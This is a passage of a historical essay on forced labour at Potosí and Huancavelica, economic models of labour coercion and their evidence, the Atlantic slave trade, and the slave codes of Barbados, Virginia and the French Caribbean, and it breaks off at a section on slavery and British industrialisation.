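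Guairas worked well only with rich ore. The rock near the surface was crumbly and full of silver, but by the 1560s miners had dug most of it out. The ore below was harder and often contained zinc, lead or tin, which made it difficult to smelt in a guaira. Fuel was also becoming more expensive. Output fell, and so did the crown's income, because the king took a fifth of the silver.

Refiners at Pachuca in Mexico had found an alternative to smelting in the 1550s. Mercury binds to silver and can draw it out of powdered rock that smelts badly. The historian Lane describes the process in *Potosí*. Workers crushed the ore under heavy stamps driven by a waterwheel, then mixed the powder with salt and mercury in large open bins, sometimes heating it to speed up the process. The silver and mercury formed a soft alloy called an amalgam, which workers washed and then heated in a closed vessel until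 the mercury boiled off and left a cone of pure silver. Much of the mercury vapour condensed and could be used again, but some escaped and poisoned the workers.

Large-scale amalgamation began at Potosí after 1572. By the early 1590s Potosí had more than a hundred stamp mills running, and output peaked in 1592. Estimates of the change in labour demand are harder to find. An undated university lecture slide, *Patio method of amalgamation (blending ore with mercury) at Potosí*, gives a fourfold rise in output and a threefold rise in labour demand, but no source for either figure. If they are roughly right, the mines needed many more workers even though each produced about a third more silver.

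The technique also changed who could refine silver. Anyone with clay and fuel could build a guaira, but a stamp mill required timber, iron and water from mountain reservoirs. Guairas remained in use, but most refining passed to Spaniards who could afford a mill. Andean miners therefore lost much of their control over the silver just as Spaniards needed more of their labour.

### Toledo's bargain with the mine owners

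Toledo wanted to restore output to its level in the 1550s, when free workers had dug the silver. Epidemics had since reduced the number of workers and pushed up wages, as Dell (2010) explains in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*. In effect, Toledo offered the mine owners a bargain in which they would run the mines and mills, and the government would supply mercury and a steady flow of workers at a wage fixed below the market rate. In return, the crown would collect its fifth of a much larger quantity of silver.

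To make this work, Toledo first had to know how many men there were and where they lived. He sent inspectors across the viceroyalty to count people and their resources, and ordered more than a million people to move from scattered settlements into new towns. He also made communities pay most of their tribute in money, which forced them to sell goods or labour to Spaniards.

Toledo named the draft after the Inca *mit'a* ("turn"), which required married men throughout the empire to work for the state for several months a year, mostly in local agriculture. Under Toledo's version, men travelled up to 1,000 kilometres to work for private mine owners. Each community in sixteen or seventeen highland provinces had to send roughly one in seven of its men aged 18 to 50 to Potosí for a year, and their families went with them. By 1578 the total had settled at around 14,000 men a year. Officials divided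 them into three groups that each worked one week in three, so each man owed about seventeen weeks of labour. Community leaders had to find and deliver the men, and pay for replacements if they fell short.

A drafted man's wage was too low to live on. Gil Montero and Zagalsky report in *Colonial Organization of Mine Labour in Charcas (Present-Day Bolivia) and Its Consequences* (2016) that tribute took almost 90% of his income. He also had to contribute to royal officials' salaries and hospital costs, and buy food, clothes and the candles he used underground. His home community made up part of the difference, so Andean farmers were subsidising the mines. He usually had to earn the rest by working for hire during the two weeks in three when he was supposed to be resting.

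Amalgamation did not require a labour draft. Refiners at other Andean silver mines also used mercury, but only Potosí and a few other centres received drafted workers, and hired labour predominated almost everywhere else. The technique gave the crown and the mine owners a strong reason to want cheap labour, and they got it at Potosí because Toledo's government was able and willing to provide it.

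### The mercury mine at Huancavelica

Potosí could not refine on this scale without mercury, and the only source in the Americas was Huancavelica, in the central Andes of Peru. Andean people had long mined the deposit for cinnabar, a red mercury ore they used as a pigment, and Spaniards learned of it in 1563. Toledo seized the mines for the crown and leased them back to their former operators, who received drafted workers and a guaranteed price in return for a yearly quota of mercury. By 1577 the draft was sending 3,280 men through the mines, usually for a month at a time.

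The work at Huancavelica was more dangerous than at Potosí. Miners at Potosí faced collapsing tunnels, dust that scarred their lungs, and carbon monoxide from candles and torches. Those at Huancavelica also breathed mercury vapour, especially at the refining ovens. A critic called the mines a public slaughterhouse, while one viceroy described them as the axles on which the kingdom's wheels turned.

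Officials tried to make the work safer. Toledo banned night work in the mines, a later viceroy repeated the ban in about 1590, and in 1598 Luis de Velasco banned it again and threatened offenders with banishment and a fine of 500 pesos. The repeated bans suggest that mine owners were ignoring the rule. The owners argued that day and night were the same underground, and that running two shifts improved the air by making the tunnels less crowded. They also claimed that Andean workers preferred nights because night workers did five shifts a week instead of six, and that some volunteered for extra shifts at higher pay. The owners had an interest in saying this, but they were right that crowding made the air worse. Some workers may well have preferred nights, since forced labourers could still care about their hours.

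Capoche recorded a case at Potosí in which the safety rules worked almost as intended. An inspector found a dangerous gallery in a mine and ordered work to stop until the owner had repaired it. The owner objected in writing that the mine was secure and that the inspector was acting out of spite. Two days later the mine collapsed and killed all twenty-eight men on the night shift. The authorities imprisoned the owner, tried him and fined him 8,000 pesos, part of which went to the widows. The law provided for inspections, written orders and penalties, but nobody had the power to keep the men out of the mine after the inspector ordered work to stop.

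### Hired workers and weekend miners

At any given time, most workers at Potosí were hired rather than drafted. The historian Carlos Sempat Assadourian estimated that about 70% of the labour force was hired and 30% forced at the start of the seventeenth century. Hired workers, known as mingas, earned more than drafted ones and did most of the specialised jobs. Some learned amalgamation at Potosí and took the skill to newer mines that paid better.

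This does not mean that 70% of the work was free, because many mingas were drafted men whom low wages and tribute had pushed into extra work during their rest weeks. The same person could therefore appear in both categories in a single month. Gil Montero and Zagalsky also describe employers using force on workers recorded as hired. Toledo's ordinances let Spaniards seize people living near a mine and force them to work in it. Some employers held workers' wives to stop the men from leaving, and some community leaders "sold" labourers to mine owners.

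By the eighteenth century, people called kajchas were entering the Potosí mines at weekends, taking ore and refining it in their own small, rough mills. Mine owners called them thieves, but Barragán Romano sees them as self-employed workers who were challenging the owners' right to the ore. She finds that they included both drafted men and mingas. Their production helped silver output recover after about 1730. It also gave them some bargaining power, which Barragán Romano thinks helps explain why the owners never managed to make labour at Potosí wholly unfree.

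The draft applied to people registered in certain communities, so many men escaped it by moving to another province, though they lost their land and their place in the community. Others paid cash instead of serving. Mine owners were supposed to hire substitutes with this money but often kept it. By the end of the seventeenth century only about 4,000 drafted men were arriving each year, and the number later fell to about 3,000. Officials did little to stop the migration, which supplied workers to Spanish estates and to mines outside the draft system.

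### Two centuries of objections

Criticism of the mines began before the labour draft. In 1550 the Dominican friar Domingo de Santo Tomás told the Council of the Indies that Potosí was a mouth of hell into which Spanish greed sent people every year. Around 1615 the Andean writer Felipe Guaman Poma de Ayala addressed a long illustrated complaint to Philip III. He wrote on his drawing of Huancavelica that the Indians were being finished off in its mines. He wanted the king to reform colonial rule, not to give up the silver. Lane describes an earlier drawing in which Guaman Poma placed an Inca behind the mountain of Potosí, proudly holding up the pillars of the Spanish monarchy.

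Some of the strongest objections came from inside the government. In 1689 the Duke of Palata, then viceroy, tried to restore the labour draft, or mita, to its original size by counting migrants and making them serve. His successor, the Count of Monclova, called a council in 1691 to reconsider the system, and at first most of its members favoured abolition. Matías Lagúnez, the crown's prosecutor at the high court in Lima, argued that the mita in practice was different from the one set out in law, and that constant abuse had made it illegal. He also argued that drafted workers' low wages subsidised the mines, and that Potosí could not survive if it paid everyone what free workers earned.

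Defenders of the draft largely agreed with him about the economics. They warned that if Potosí failed, Spain's empire in the Americas would end. In 1692 the council compromised by keeping the draft but limiting it to about 4,100 men, and the mine owners got wages cut. In 1697 the king went further and ordered owners to pay drafted and free workers the same wage, lower ore quotas and pay travel costs in advance. He also banned cash payments in place of service. The mine owners, officials in Lima and La Plata (now Sucre), and the archbishop of La Plata opposed the decree. Some suspected that equal pay was a covert way of ending the draft. In 1714 the mine owners were still asking for a ban on cash payments.

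Monclova's council and the decree of 1697 are hard to describe as a lag of judgement, because a friar had condemned the mines within five years of their discovery, and a century and a half later a viceroy's council was seriously considering abolition. Enforcement did lag on the rules about pay, cash and night work, but not on the draft itself, which the crown was running. It is less clear whether the draft was also a reversal. By the 1570s indigenous slavery had been banned for thirty years under the New Laws, but drafted men were legally free and earned a wage, and officials had already been calling up a seventh of a community's men for local work. Toledo could therefore present the mita as an extension of existing practice, though it was an enormous one, and he made it when the silver became profitable again.

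In the later eighteenth century, one of the highest officials at the court in La Plata questioned the old assumption that the state depended on silver. The Cortes of Cádiz, the assembly that gave Spain its first constitution, abolished the mita in 1812. By then Potosí was in steep decline, and abolition cost the crown much less than it would have in 1592.

### When scarce labour leads to coercion

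In 1970 the economist Evsey Domar proposed that slavery and serfdom are more likely where labour is scarce. If land is plentiful and people are few, a free worker can demand high wages or leave and farm alone, so employers have much to gain from using force. But scarcity also gives workers better places to go, and historians of medieval Europe had already used this effect to explain why serfdom declined in the west after the Black Death of 1346 to 1353.

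*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) combines the two effects in one model. An employer meets a worker and decides how much to spend on coercion, such as armed guards or influence over the courts. The employer then offers terms that include a reward if the work succeeds and a punishment if it fails. Refusing is worth *ū* − *g* to the worker, where *ū* is her outside option (what she could get elsewhere) and *g* is the harm the employer can do to her as she leaves. The larger *g* is, the worse the terms she will accept.

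Coercion is most useful to an employer who wants hard work. A worker who tries harder succeeds more often, so the employer pays the reward for success more often and saves more by using threats to reduce it. When output becomes more valuable, employers want more effort and therefore use more coercion. When workers have better alternatives elsewhere, effort becomes more expensive, so employers settle for less of it and have less use for force.

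When labour is scarce, less is produced and its price rises, but so does the wage workers could earn elsewhere. In the model, scarcity increases coercion only if its direct effect is to raise the value of output by more than it raises that wage.

In an invented example, a worker's output is worth 100 and her outside option is worth 40, a gap of 60. An epidemic then raises the value of her output to 130. If her outside option rises to 50, the gap widens to 80 and employers use more coercion. If it rises to 80 instead, the gap narrows to 50 and they use less. The value of output rises by the same amount in both cases, so the difference in coercion comes from what the worker can get elsewhere.

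Acemoglu and Wolitzky also find that, in their model, coercion makes people work harder but always lowers total welfare, because the employer pays for force in order to take something from the worker. High output from forced labour is therefore not evidence that the system is efficient.

Potosí in the 1570s fits the first case in the example. Amalgamation had raised the value of a miner's work, and epidemics had made miners scarce. Scarcity had also improved workers' outside options, as the rise in wages shows, but Toledo's government reduced them. Men now needed cash for tribute, and officials had registered them in towns where they were easier to find. Dell adds that the crown restricted large private estates in the draft districts because estate owners competed with the mines for labour.

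The seventeenth century also fits this pattern. As the ore grew poorer and output fell, mine owners had less to gain from forced labour. Workers also had more ways to avoid it, since migrants found work on estates and in other mines. The number of drafted men who arrived fell by more than two-thirds. It did not rise again when output recovered in the eighteenth century, but, according to Lane, mine owners set higher and higher ore quotas for the men who came.

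The model fits less well on who paid for the coercion. Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that each employer pays for his own coercion, and they leave the politics of getting a government to help for later work. At Potosí the government supplied most of the force, so the owners had little reason to hold back. Viceroys set the limits because they worried about administrative costs and about killing off the population, as earlier mining had done in the Caribbean. The model therefore does more to explain why the owners wanted the draft than why the crown provided it and kept it in law for over two centuries.

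Europe after the Black Death was the original puzzle for Domar's hypothesis. The historian Robert Brenner pointed out in 1976 that population losses accompanied less coercion in the west but more in the east, where landlords imposed the "second serfdom". Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that western serfs could escape to towns, which gave them a much better alternative when labour became scarce. Eastern towns were fewer and weaker, and western demand for eastern grain kept the value of farm work high. This explanation is plausible, but they offer it as an interpretation of events that were already known, and the two halves of Europe differed in many other ways.

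*Contagious coercion* (Raster, 2023) provides a more direct test for part of the east. Raster collected thousands of records of the work that Estonian serfs owed their lords, and compared manors that lost different numbers of people in the plagues of 1605–06, 1657 and 1710–12. The last of these plagues killed an estimated 57% of Estonia's population. Deaths varied greatly from place to place, and Raster found no link between a manor's death toll and its earlier characteristics. Labour duties rose where workers had become scarcer, and the effect was stronger where serfs lacked outside options. The model predicts this for a country where German-speaking lords controlled access to the towns and helped one another recover runaways.

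### Effects two centuries later

Dell examined whether the mita still makes people poorer. Communities on one side of the draft's boundary sent a fixed share of their men, while those on the other side sent none. If places just inside and just outside the boundary were alike before 1573, differences between them today may be due to the draft. Dell used only a stretch of the boundary in southern Peru where altitude and ethnic make-up are similar on both sides. Spanish tax records from 1572 also show no clear difference there in what officials thought each community could pay. Dell left out Cusco, the old Inca capital, which might have been richer for other reasons.

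Household consumption in 2001 was about 25% lower in the former mita districts. Stunting (being very short for one's age, often a sign of poor nutrition) was about 6 percentage points more common among schoolchildren aged six to nine. Across the region, an average of 40% of schoolchildren that age were stunted.

Dell attributes the difference to land tenure. The crown had kept large estates out of the mita districts, so they grew up mainly on the other side of the boundary, where their owners had secure property and enough political influence to get roads built. In the mita districts, Peru abolished communal landholding soon after the draft ended but gave small farmers no reliable title in its place, and outsiders seized much of their land. Today these districts have fewer road connections and more subsistence farmers. The study therefore compares areas subject to the draft with areas around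 large estates that had their own attached workers. It can't show how much better off people would have been under free labour and secure smallholdings, because neither side of the boundary had them.

The consumption result is less secure than the stunting result. Dell allowed for gradual geographical change in several ways, and in the most flexible of them the estimated fall in consumption was of similar size but no longer statistically significant. Conley and Kelly (2024) raised this problem much more forcefully in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*. Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other, so a survey of 1,477 households contains much less evidence than 1,477 independent observations would, and two unrelated things that both vary across a map can easily appear connected. In the consumption regression they examined, the original p-value (the probability of a result at least this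 strong if the draft had no effect) was 0.001. Adding a simple geographical trend raised it to 0.32, and their preferred method gave 0.19, both far above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Kelly's earlier paper, *Persistence, Randomization, and Spatial Noise* (2021), had tested twenty such studies, including Dell's, and found that few performed much better than artificial data with realistic geographical patterns. Conley and Kelly stress that a weak result does not prove there was no effect, and that a problem in one regression does not necessarily affect the others in the same paper. They did not retest the stunting result, which rests on measurements of over 100,000 children within 50 kilometres of the boundary.

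Migration makes the result harder to interpret even if it holds up. Carpio and Guerrero (2016), in *Migration as a channel of persistence*, found that former mita districts have 47% fewer surnames today than districts outside the boundary. They take this as a sign of historical migration, which fits 1689 parish records showing that people with ancestors from elsewhere were more common outside the draft area. Dell accepts that stronger or more skilled people may have been more likely to leave. If so, part of the present gap comes from who fled the draft, since their descendants are now in the comparison group.

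## Sugar, African slavery and the writing of slave codes, 1500 to 1780

At Potosí the government sent mine owners a new draft of workers each year, whereas sugar planters bought people and owned them and their children for life. This is chattel slavery, in which a person is property that an owner can sell or leave to heirs. Between about 1550 and 1700, planters and merchants made it the main labour system of Brazil and the Caribbean.

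### How a sugar plantation worked

Cut cane starts to spoil within a day or two, so a planter needed fields, a mill and a boiling house close together. Workers fed the cane between heavy rollers turned by wind, water or animals, and the juice ran down to the boiling house. There they ladled it along a row of copper kettles, each smaller than the last, and skimmed off the scum until the sugar was ready to crystallise. Then they left it in clay pots for weeks while the molasses drained out. At harvest the mill and kettles ran day and night, and exhausted workers lost fingers and arms in the rollers.

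Planters divided field workers into gangs by strength. The strongest dug the planting holes and cut the cane, while children weeded, and a driver with a whip set the pace. The economic historian Robert Fogel, quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Not Just Plantations, but Factories* (2019), argued that sugar planters achieved industrial discipline more than a century before English factory owners did. He attributed this partly to the gang system and partly to the "extraordinary degree of force" that planters could use.

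A planter had to pay for land, copper, livestock and enslaved people before he sold any sugar, and few had enough savings to do so. Bennett's *Merchant Capital and the Origins of the Barbados Sugar Boom, 1627-1672* traces much of the money in Barbados to London merchants, who moved their capital there during the English Civil War. Planters also used enslaved people as security for loans, since a creditor could have them sold if the planter failed to pay.

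Brazil was exporting sugar by 1526. By the early seventeenth century it produced more than the Atlantic islands or the Spanish Caribbean, partly because the Portuguese held territory on both sides of the ocean, according to a history excerpted in Far Outliers' *Dutch & Portuguese Role in Barbados* (2024). English settlers reached Barbados in 1627 and planted tobacco. When the price of tobacco collapsed, some switched to sugar in the 1640s. King's Collections' *The introduction of sugar cane* credits the Dutch, who then occupied part of Brazil, with passing on the technique. Process History, a historians' blog, gives more credit to the Portuguese and the people they enslaved, who knew when to cut the cane and how to build the boiling houses.

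In *Sweet Negotiations*, Menard shows that Barbados was well on its way to becoming a slave society before sugar was its main crop, and he prefers to speak of a sugar boom rather than a sugar revolution. Population figures in *English Societal Laws as the Origins of the Comprehensive Slave Laws* (2021) fit this view. In 1643, when the switch to sugar had barely begun, Barbados had 6,400 enslaved Africans and 18,600 white colonists. By 1724 the white population had hardly changed, but there were 55,206 enslaved people. The colonists had accepted slavery before sugar arrived, and sugar gave them a reason to buy many more people.

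Planters then took the system to the Leeward Islands and Jamaica, and French colonists built their own version in Martinique, Guadeloupe and Saint-Domingue (now Haiti).

### The size of the trade

SlaveVoyages' *Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade*, a database scholars assembled from shipping records, currently estimates that slavers forced 12,521,337 people onto ships in Africa between 1501 and 1866. About 10.7 million landed, mainly in the Americas. The other 1.8 million, or roughly one in seven, died on the way. Nobody has a reliable count of those who died during capture, on the march to the coast or while waiting for a ship.

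| Period | People embarked | On Portuguese and Brazilian ships | On British ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1501–1550 | 64,125 | 32,387 | 0 |
| 1551–1600 | 213,380 | 121,804 | 1,922 |
| 1601–1650 | 667,894 | 469,128 | 33,695 |
| 1651–1700 | 1,207,740 | 542,065 | 394,567 |
| 1701–1750 | 2,560,634 | 1,011,143 | 964,639 |
| 1751–1800 | 3,933,985 | 1,201,860 | 1,580,659 |
| 1801–1866 | 3,873,579 | 2,469,879 | 283,959 |

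The totals are much less exact than they look. The editors' essay, SlaveVoyages (2008), reports that the database covers about 36,000 voyages but records the number of people embarked for only 8,285 of them and the number landed for 18,346. The editors estimate the rest. Manning and Liu (2020), in *Research Note on Captive Atlantic Flows*, give this approach some support, finding that the average number of captives per ship on a given route changed little over two centuries. David Eltis, a historian who co-edits the database, told 15 Minute History, a University of Texas podcast, that new records might raise the total to 13 million. One older estimate is 15.4 million.

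Eltis also thinks English-speaking readers misjudge where most captives went. By his count, almost two-thirds ended up in Brazil and Spanish America, including people whom merchants landed in the British Caribbean and then sold on.

Planters in the sugar islands of the British Caribbean worked enslaved people so hard that deaths outnumbered births, and they bought replacements. The region received more than 2 million Africans, yet only about 775,000 enslaved people lived there in 1807. Resale to other colonies explains part of this difference. Mainland North America received some 380,000 Africans, and its enslaved population had grown to 4 million by the Civil War.

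Captives fought back on at least one voyage in ten, usually near the African coast. The historian John Harris notes that merchants responded by hiring larger crews, which raised their costs. Some scholars think resistance kept about a million people from being shipped, though that figure depends on guessing how large the trade would have been without it.

### Why planters bought Africans

Colonists on Hispaniola had held enslaved Africans since the start of the sixteenth century, though some writers have blamed Las Casas for bringing African slavery to the Americas. In 1516 he proposed that colonists import slaves, black and white, so that they could release the islanders, and he repeated the idea in later petitions. Other people on Hispaniola were also asking for more enslaved Africans then. In 1518 Charles V licensed a courtier to send 4,000 Africans to the Caribbean.

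Las Casas changed his mind about African slavery when he learned how the Portuguese obtained their captives. In his *History of the Indies*, which he worked on until about 1561, he wrote that enslaving Africans was as unjust as enslaving indigenous people. He was not sure that his ignorance and good intentions would excuse him before God. The book first appeared in print in 1875, too late to slow the slave trade.

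By then others had objected. Afonso I, the Christian king of Kongo, complained to the king of Portugal in 1526 that traders were seizing free people, including nobles and his own relatives. The Portuguese priest Fernão de Oliveira condemned the trade in print in 1555. In 1569 the Spanish Dominican Tomás de Mercado advised the merchants of Seville to keep out of it because sellers had got so many captives by force or fraud. SlaveVoyages therefore goes too far in claiming that, until about two centuries ago, Europeans who thought about the trade saw no moral difference between shipping Africans and shipping textiles.

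Even so, 114 years passed between the first Portuguese captives from beyond Cape Bojador and Oliveira's book, whereas the Spanish court had taken about three years to doubt whether Columbus could sell islanders. The Portuguese delay looks much more like a lag of judgement, at least among Europeans, than anything in the Spanish debate over indigenous slavery. The first protective ruling came in 1686, when the Holy Office in Rome declared that buyers had to ask whether a captive's enslavement was just and that owners had to free anyone slavers had wrongly seized, but no Catholic government enforced it.

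Laws that protected indigenous people but not Africans could have made matters worse by shifting the demand for slaves to Africans. Brown told 80,000 Hours that Europeans turned to West Africans when enslaving Native Americans became politically difficult and costly. In *Atlantic Cataclysm* (2025), Eltis puts more weight on disease among indigenous people.

If the New Laws of 1542 had pushed Spanish colonists towards enslaving Africans, the trade should have jumped soon afterwards. Shipping figures, though only a rough test, show no large, immediate effect. Slavers embarked about 51,000 people in 1526–50 and 61,000 in 1551–75, an increase of only a fifth. The number then jumped to 152,000 in 1576–1600. A delayed effect is possible, since early records are thin and colonists evaded the New Laws for decades.

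In Brazil the causes of the shift from indigenous to African slavery are harder to separate. Epidemics killed a large part of the indigenous population around Bahia in the 1560s, and in 1570 the Portuguese crown restricted indigenous slavery. The historian Stuart Schwartz found that Africans made up 7% of the enslaved workers on one large Bahian estate in 1572, 37% in 1591 and all of them by 1638. Africans cost much more than indigenous captives, so planters also needed good sugar prices to make the change.

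The English colonies are a better test because they had nothing like the New Laws. After settlers founded Charleston in Carolina in 1670, its traders gave guns and cloth to allied peoples such as the Westo, and later the Yamasee and the Creek, in exchange for captives from other indigenous communities, some of them from the Spanish missions in Florida. In *The Indian Slave Trade* (2002), the historian Alan Gallay estimates that the English trade in the South enslaved 24,000 to 51,000 people by 1715, and that until then Carolina exported more indigenous captives than it imported Africans. Merchants sent many of the captives to the Caribbean, where they could not escape back home. The colony's proprietors in London tried to limit the trade, but many of the officials meant to enforce the limits were also traders.

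In 1682, Virginia's assembly declared that all Indians whom neighbouring Indians sold as slaves were slaves, regardless of earlier laws (*An act to repeale a former law makeing Indians and others ffree*, Encyclopedia Virginia, 2020).

The Carolina trade shrank after the Yamasee and their allies attacked the colony in 1715. By then war, raids and disease had emptied much of the surrounding country, while ships were bringing Africans in growing numbers. English planters thus switched to African labour, as the Spanish and Portuguese had, even though they had no comparable law protecting indigenous people. Such a law would have made no difference in Barbados, which had no indigenous population when the English arrived. The Iberian laws may have hastened the move to African labour, but disease, sugar prices and a dependable supply of captives would probably have caused most of it anyway.

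None of this explains why planters did not enslave Europeans. England had convicts and many poor people, and shipped some of them to the colonies as servants for a fixed term. Eltis finds it striking that nobody enslaved them, and infers that prejudice against black people existed from the beginning. The medieval rule against enslaving people of one's own religion could explain the same fact without race. That explanation fails once Africans become Christians and remain slaves, a problem colonial lawmakers soon faced.

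### African sellers and European guns

Europeans rarely captured people themselves and depended on local rulers and merchants for captives. Brown estimates that disease killed 40 to 50% of Europeans sent to West Africa within six months. He describes the trade as the wealthy and powerful of two worlds conspiring against the poor, the defeated and people condemned for crimes. Minding the Campus' *David Eltis Recovers the Complex, Global Truth Behind the Atlantic Slave Trade* (2025) reports that African sellers demanded particular textiles, metal goods and firearms, and refused goods of poor quality.

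The historian Jennifer Morgan, in Smithsonian magazine's *How the Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade Continues to Impact Modern Life*, describes how Europeans and Americans blamed Africans for the trade, and later used the supposed savagery of African slave traders to justify colonial rule. Her warning is fair, but the African sellers still matter to a history of moral restraint. Afonso of Kongo took part in the trade and also tried to control it. He set up a board to check that captives were lawfully enslaved, so he objected to the theft of free subjects, not to slavery.

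Some historians think the gun trade trapped African rulers in a cycle of raiding. A ruler whose neighbours had guns needed guns too and paid for them by selling captives, which meant more raids and gave other rulers more reason to arm. Warren Whatley tested this in *The gun-slave hypothesis and the 18th century British slave trade* (2018) by comparing yearly British gunpowder exports to Africa with the number of captives on British ships. Unusually large gunpowder shipments led to more captives, which then led to more gunpowder shipments for another two or three years. Whatley repeated the test with seventeen non-lethal goods and did not find the same pattern.

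The result is good evidence for a cycle on the coasts where the British traded, but it is weaker as an explanation of the whole trade. Textiles were a larger part of what sellers bought than guns were, and African states had their own reasons for going to war. By Eltis's count, West Central Africa supplied about 46% of all captives, and the Portuguese, who dominated much of the trade there, restricted the sale of guns.

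### Nunn's study of the effects on Africa

The economist Nathan Nunn found in *The Long-Term Effects of Africa's Slave Trades* (2008) that African countries that had lost more people to the slave trades, relative to their land area, had lower incomes per person in 2000. Nunn covered 52 modern countries and the trades across the Atlantic, the Sahara, the Red Sea and the Indian Ocean between 1400 and 1900. He used shipping records to count the people who left each coast, and records of enslaved people's ethnic groups, such as those in plantation inventories, to estimate how many had come from countries further inland.

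Nunn's evidence suggests that the trade took more captives from prosperous places than from poor and badly governed ones. The areas that lost the most people tended to be densely populated in 1400, which was usually a sign of prosperity. He also used each country's distance from the overseas slave markets to estimate the trade's effect on modern income. Distance affected how many captives merchants took, so it could isolate that effect if it had no other influence on modern income. In this test too, countries that lost more captives had lower incomes today.

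That condition may not hold, because a country's location also affected its other trade and its experience of colonial rule. The sample is small, and neighbouring countries resemble one another, so Conley and Kelly's worry about Dell's study of the mita applies here too. In *Is There a Long-Term Effect of Africa's Slave Trades?* (2013), Margherita Bottero and Björn Wallace repeated the comparison for earlier years and found that the effect was close to zero in 1960 and became statistically significant only in 1970. The slave trades may have damaged the ability to govern, which mattered only after independence, or Nunn's figures may reflect something that happened in the 1960s.

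In *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* (2011), Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon proposed mistrust as a mechanism. They found that people from ethnic groups that had lost many members to the trade reported less trust in relatives, neighbours and local government. Eltis replies that the trade depended on stable, trusting relationships between merchants, and that most captives came from wars, not from the kidnappings that Nunn emphasises. The first point is a weak answer, because merchants could trust each other while everyone else had reason to fear them.

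### The Barbados code of 1661

English planters bought Africans for decades before they had a full body of law on slavery. In 1636 the governor and council of Barbados resolved that Africans and Indians brought for sale would serve for life unless they had a contract. According to Slavery, Law, and Power's *The Barbados Code*, Governor Humphrey Walrond later asked the assembly to pass a more complete slave code. It refused, so he dismissed it and called another, which agreed. The earliest surviving copy of the code dates from 1667 and includes amendments.

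The preamble calls Africans a "dangerous kind of people" and says that English law offered no guide to governing slaves, according to the transcription in Laws of Enslavement and Freedom, an online archive of colonial statutes. It promises to protect them as the colonists protected "other goods and chattels", and somewhat more because they were human. The twenty-three clauses provide little of this protection. Owners had to provide clothes once a year. An enslaved person who struck a Christian was to be whipped, and for a second offence the constable would also slit his nose and burn his face. Two justices and three landowners could sentence an enslaved person to death for a serious crime without a jury. If he died while his master was punishing him, nobody was legally responsible.

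A master who killed his own slave out of pure cruelty owed a fine of 3,000 pounds of sugar. A separate act that year covered servants, who were mostly poor Europeans and could go to court over their terms of service. The assembly had heard that some masters were murdering servants and burying them quickly to hide it, so it required neighbours and an official to inspect the body before burial. The fine for burying a Christian servant without an inspection was 20,000 pounds of sugar, nearly seven times the fine for deliberately killing a slave.

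English law had an old form of bondage, villeinage, and the planter Edward Long later argued that Barbados had copied its slave laws from it. *English Societal Laws as the Origins of the Comprehensive Slave Laws* also finds borrowing from property, vagrancy and martial law. But the colonists kept the lord's power without the limits that English law had placed on it. An English lord could not lawfully kill or maim a villein, and a villein's child by a free father was free.

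The code divided people into Christians and "Negroes", as though nobody could be both, and did not mention inheritance or what happened when a slave was baptised. In 1668 the assembly classed slaves as real estate, which helped a dead planter's heirs keep them from his creditors. In 1676 it banned Quakers from bringing enslaved people to their meetings.

### Virginia's laws on birth, baptism and race

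Elizabeth Key, a Christian, was the daughter of an African woman and an English colonist in Virginia. When her master's heirs tried to keep her as a slave, she sued, arguing that her father was free, that she had been baptised and that her term of service was long over. She won her freedom in 1656.

Virginia's lawmakers then ruled out two of her arguments. In December 1662 they noted that "some doubts" had arisen about the status of children of Englishmen and African women, and declared that every child would be slave or free according to the condition of the mother. Encyclopedia Virginia's *Negro womens children to serve according to the condition of the mother* (2020) points out that this reversed the usual English rule, under which status came from the father. An owner who fathered a child by a woman he enslaved now owned the child. In 1667 the assembly ruled that baptism did not make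 a slave free. Its stated purpose was to encourage masters to let their slaves become Christians.

These two acts are the clearest reversals in the English colonies. A court had recently freed someone on the old principles, and lawmakers changed those principles when slavery was becoming more valuable. Both rules had precedents elsewhere. The rule about mothers was over a thousand years old in Roman law, and Spanish and Portuguese owners had long kept slaves who converted after capture. But Virginians were abandoning their own law, and they chose the part of the Roman tradition that favoured owners, leaving out its statement that all people are born free by nature.

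In 1705, Virginia combined its rules in *An act concerning Servants and Slaves*, reproduced by Encyclopedia Virginia. The act made slaves of imported servants who had not been Christians in their native country, even if they converted later. It exempted "Turks and Moors" at peace with the queen and people who could prove they had been free in a Christian country. A master who killed a slave while punishing him for resistance committed no crime. If a slave ran away and ignored a public order to return, anyone could kill him, and the public would compensate his owner.

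Other clauses applied to free people. A free black or indigenous person who raised a hand against a Christian, even in a fair quarrel, received thirty lashes, unless that Christian was also black, mulatto or indigenous. Free black and indigenous people, even Christians, could not buy white Christian servants. A white person who married a black or mulatto partner faced six months in prison. These clauses kept the old religious language, but "Christian" had largely come to mean white.

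### The French Code Noir of 1685

Louis XIV's Code Noir ("black code"), a royal edict for the French Caribbean, handled religion quite differently. It ordered owners to have their slaves baptised and taught the Catholic faith, and to give them Sundays off. As in Virginia, baptism did not free anyone, and children took their mother's status. The edict also classed slaves as movable property. *'Property in Humans'* (Titley, 2018) uses this classification to show that French ideas about property and struggles between the crown and colonial owners, as well as ideas about race, shaped slavery.

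Under the edict, a runaway who stayed away for a month was to have his ears cut off and be branded. The penalty for a second escape was a cut hamstring, and for a third, death. But the edict also forbade masters to torture or mutilate slaves on their own authority, required officials to prosecute masters who killed slaves, and set minimum food rations. It banned the separate sale of a husband, wife and young children who had the same owner. An unmarried master who had a child with an enslaved woman could free them both by marrying her. Freed people were to have the same rights as people born free, though colonial authorities later restricted these rights. Louisiana's 1724 version of the edict banned marriage between black and white people.

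On paper, enslaved people in the French colonies had protections that those in Barbados and Virginia lacked, and they could report a master who broke the rules. In 1788 fourteen enslaved people in Saint-Domingue told officials that the coffee planter Nicolas Le Jeune had killed several slaves and was torturing two women he suspected of poisoning. Investigators found the women in chains with burned legs, and both soon died. White colonists petitioned on Le Jeune's behalf, and the court acquitted him.

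## How much wealth slavery and colonies produced: the dispute from 1944 to 2026

The white colonists who petitioned for Nicolas Le Jeune were defending a system that had made some of them rich. Historians have argued since 1944 about whether slavery also made Europe rich, and especially whether it paid for Britain's Industrial Revolution. The answer matters to the claim about moral lag because it affects how much a country would have lost by giving up slavery, and who would have borne the loss.

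### The Williams thesis and the first replies

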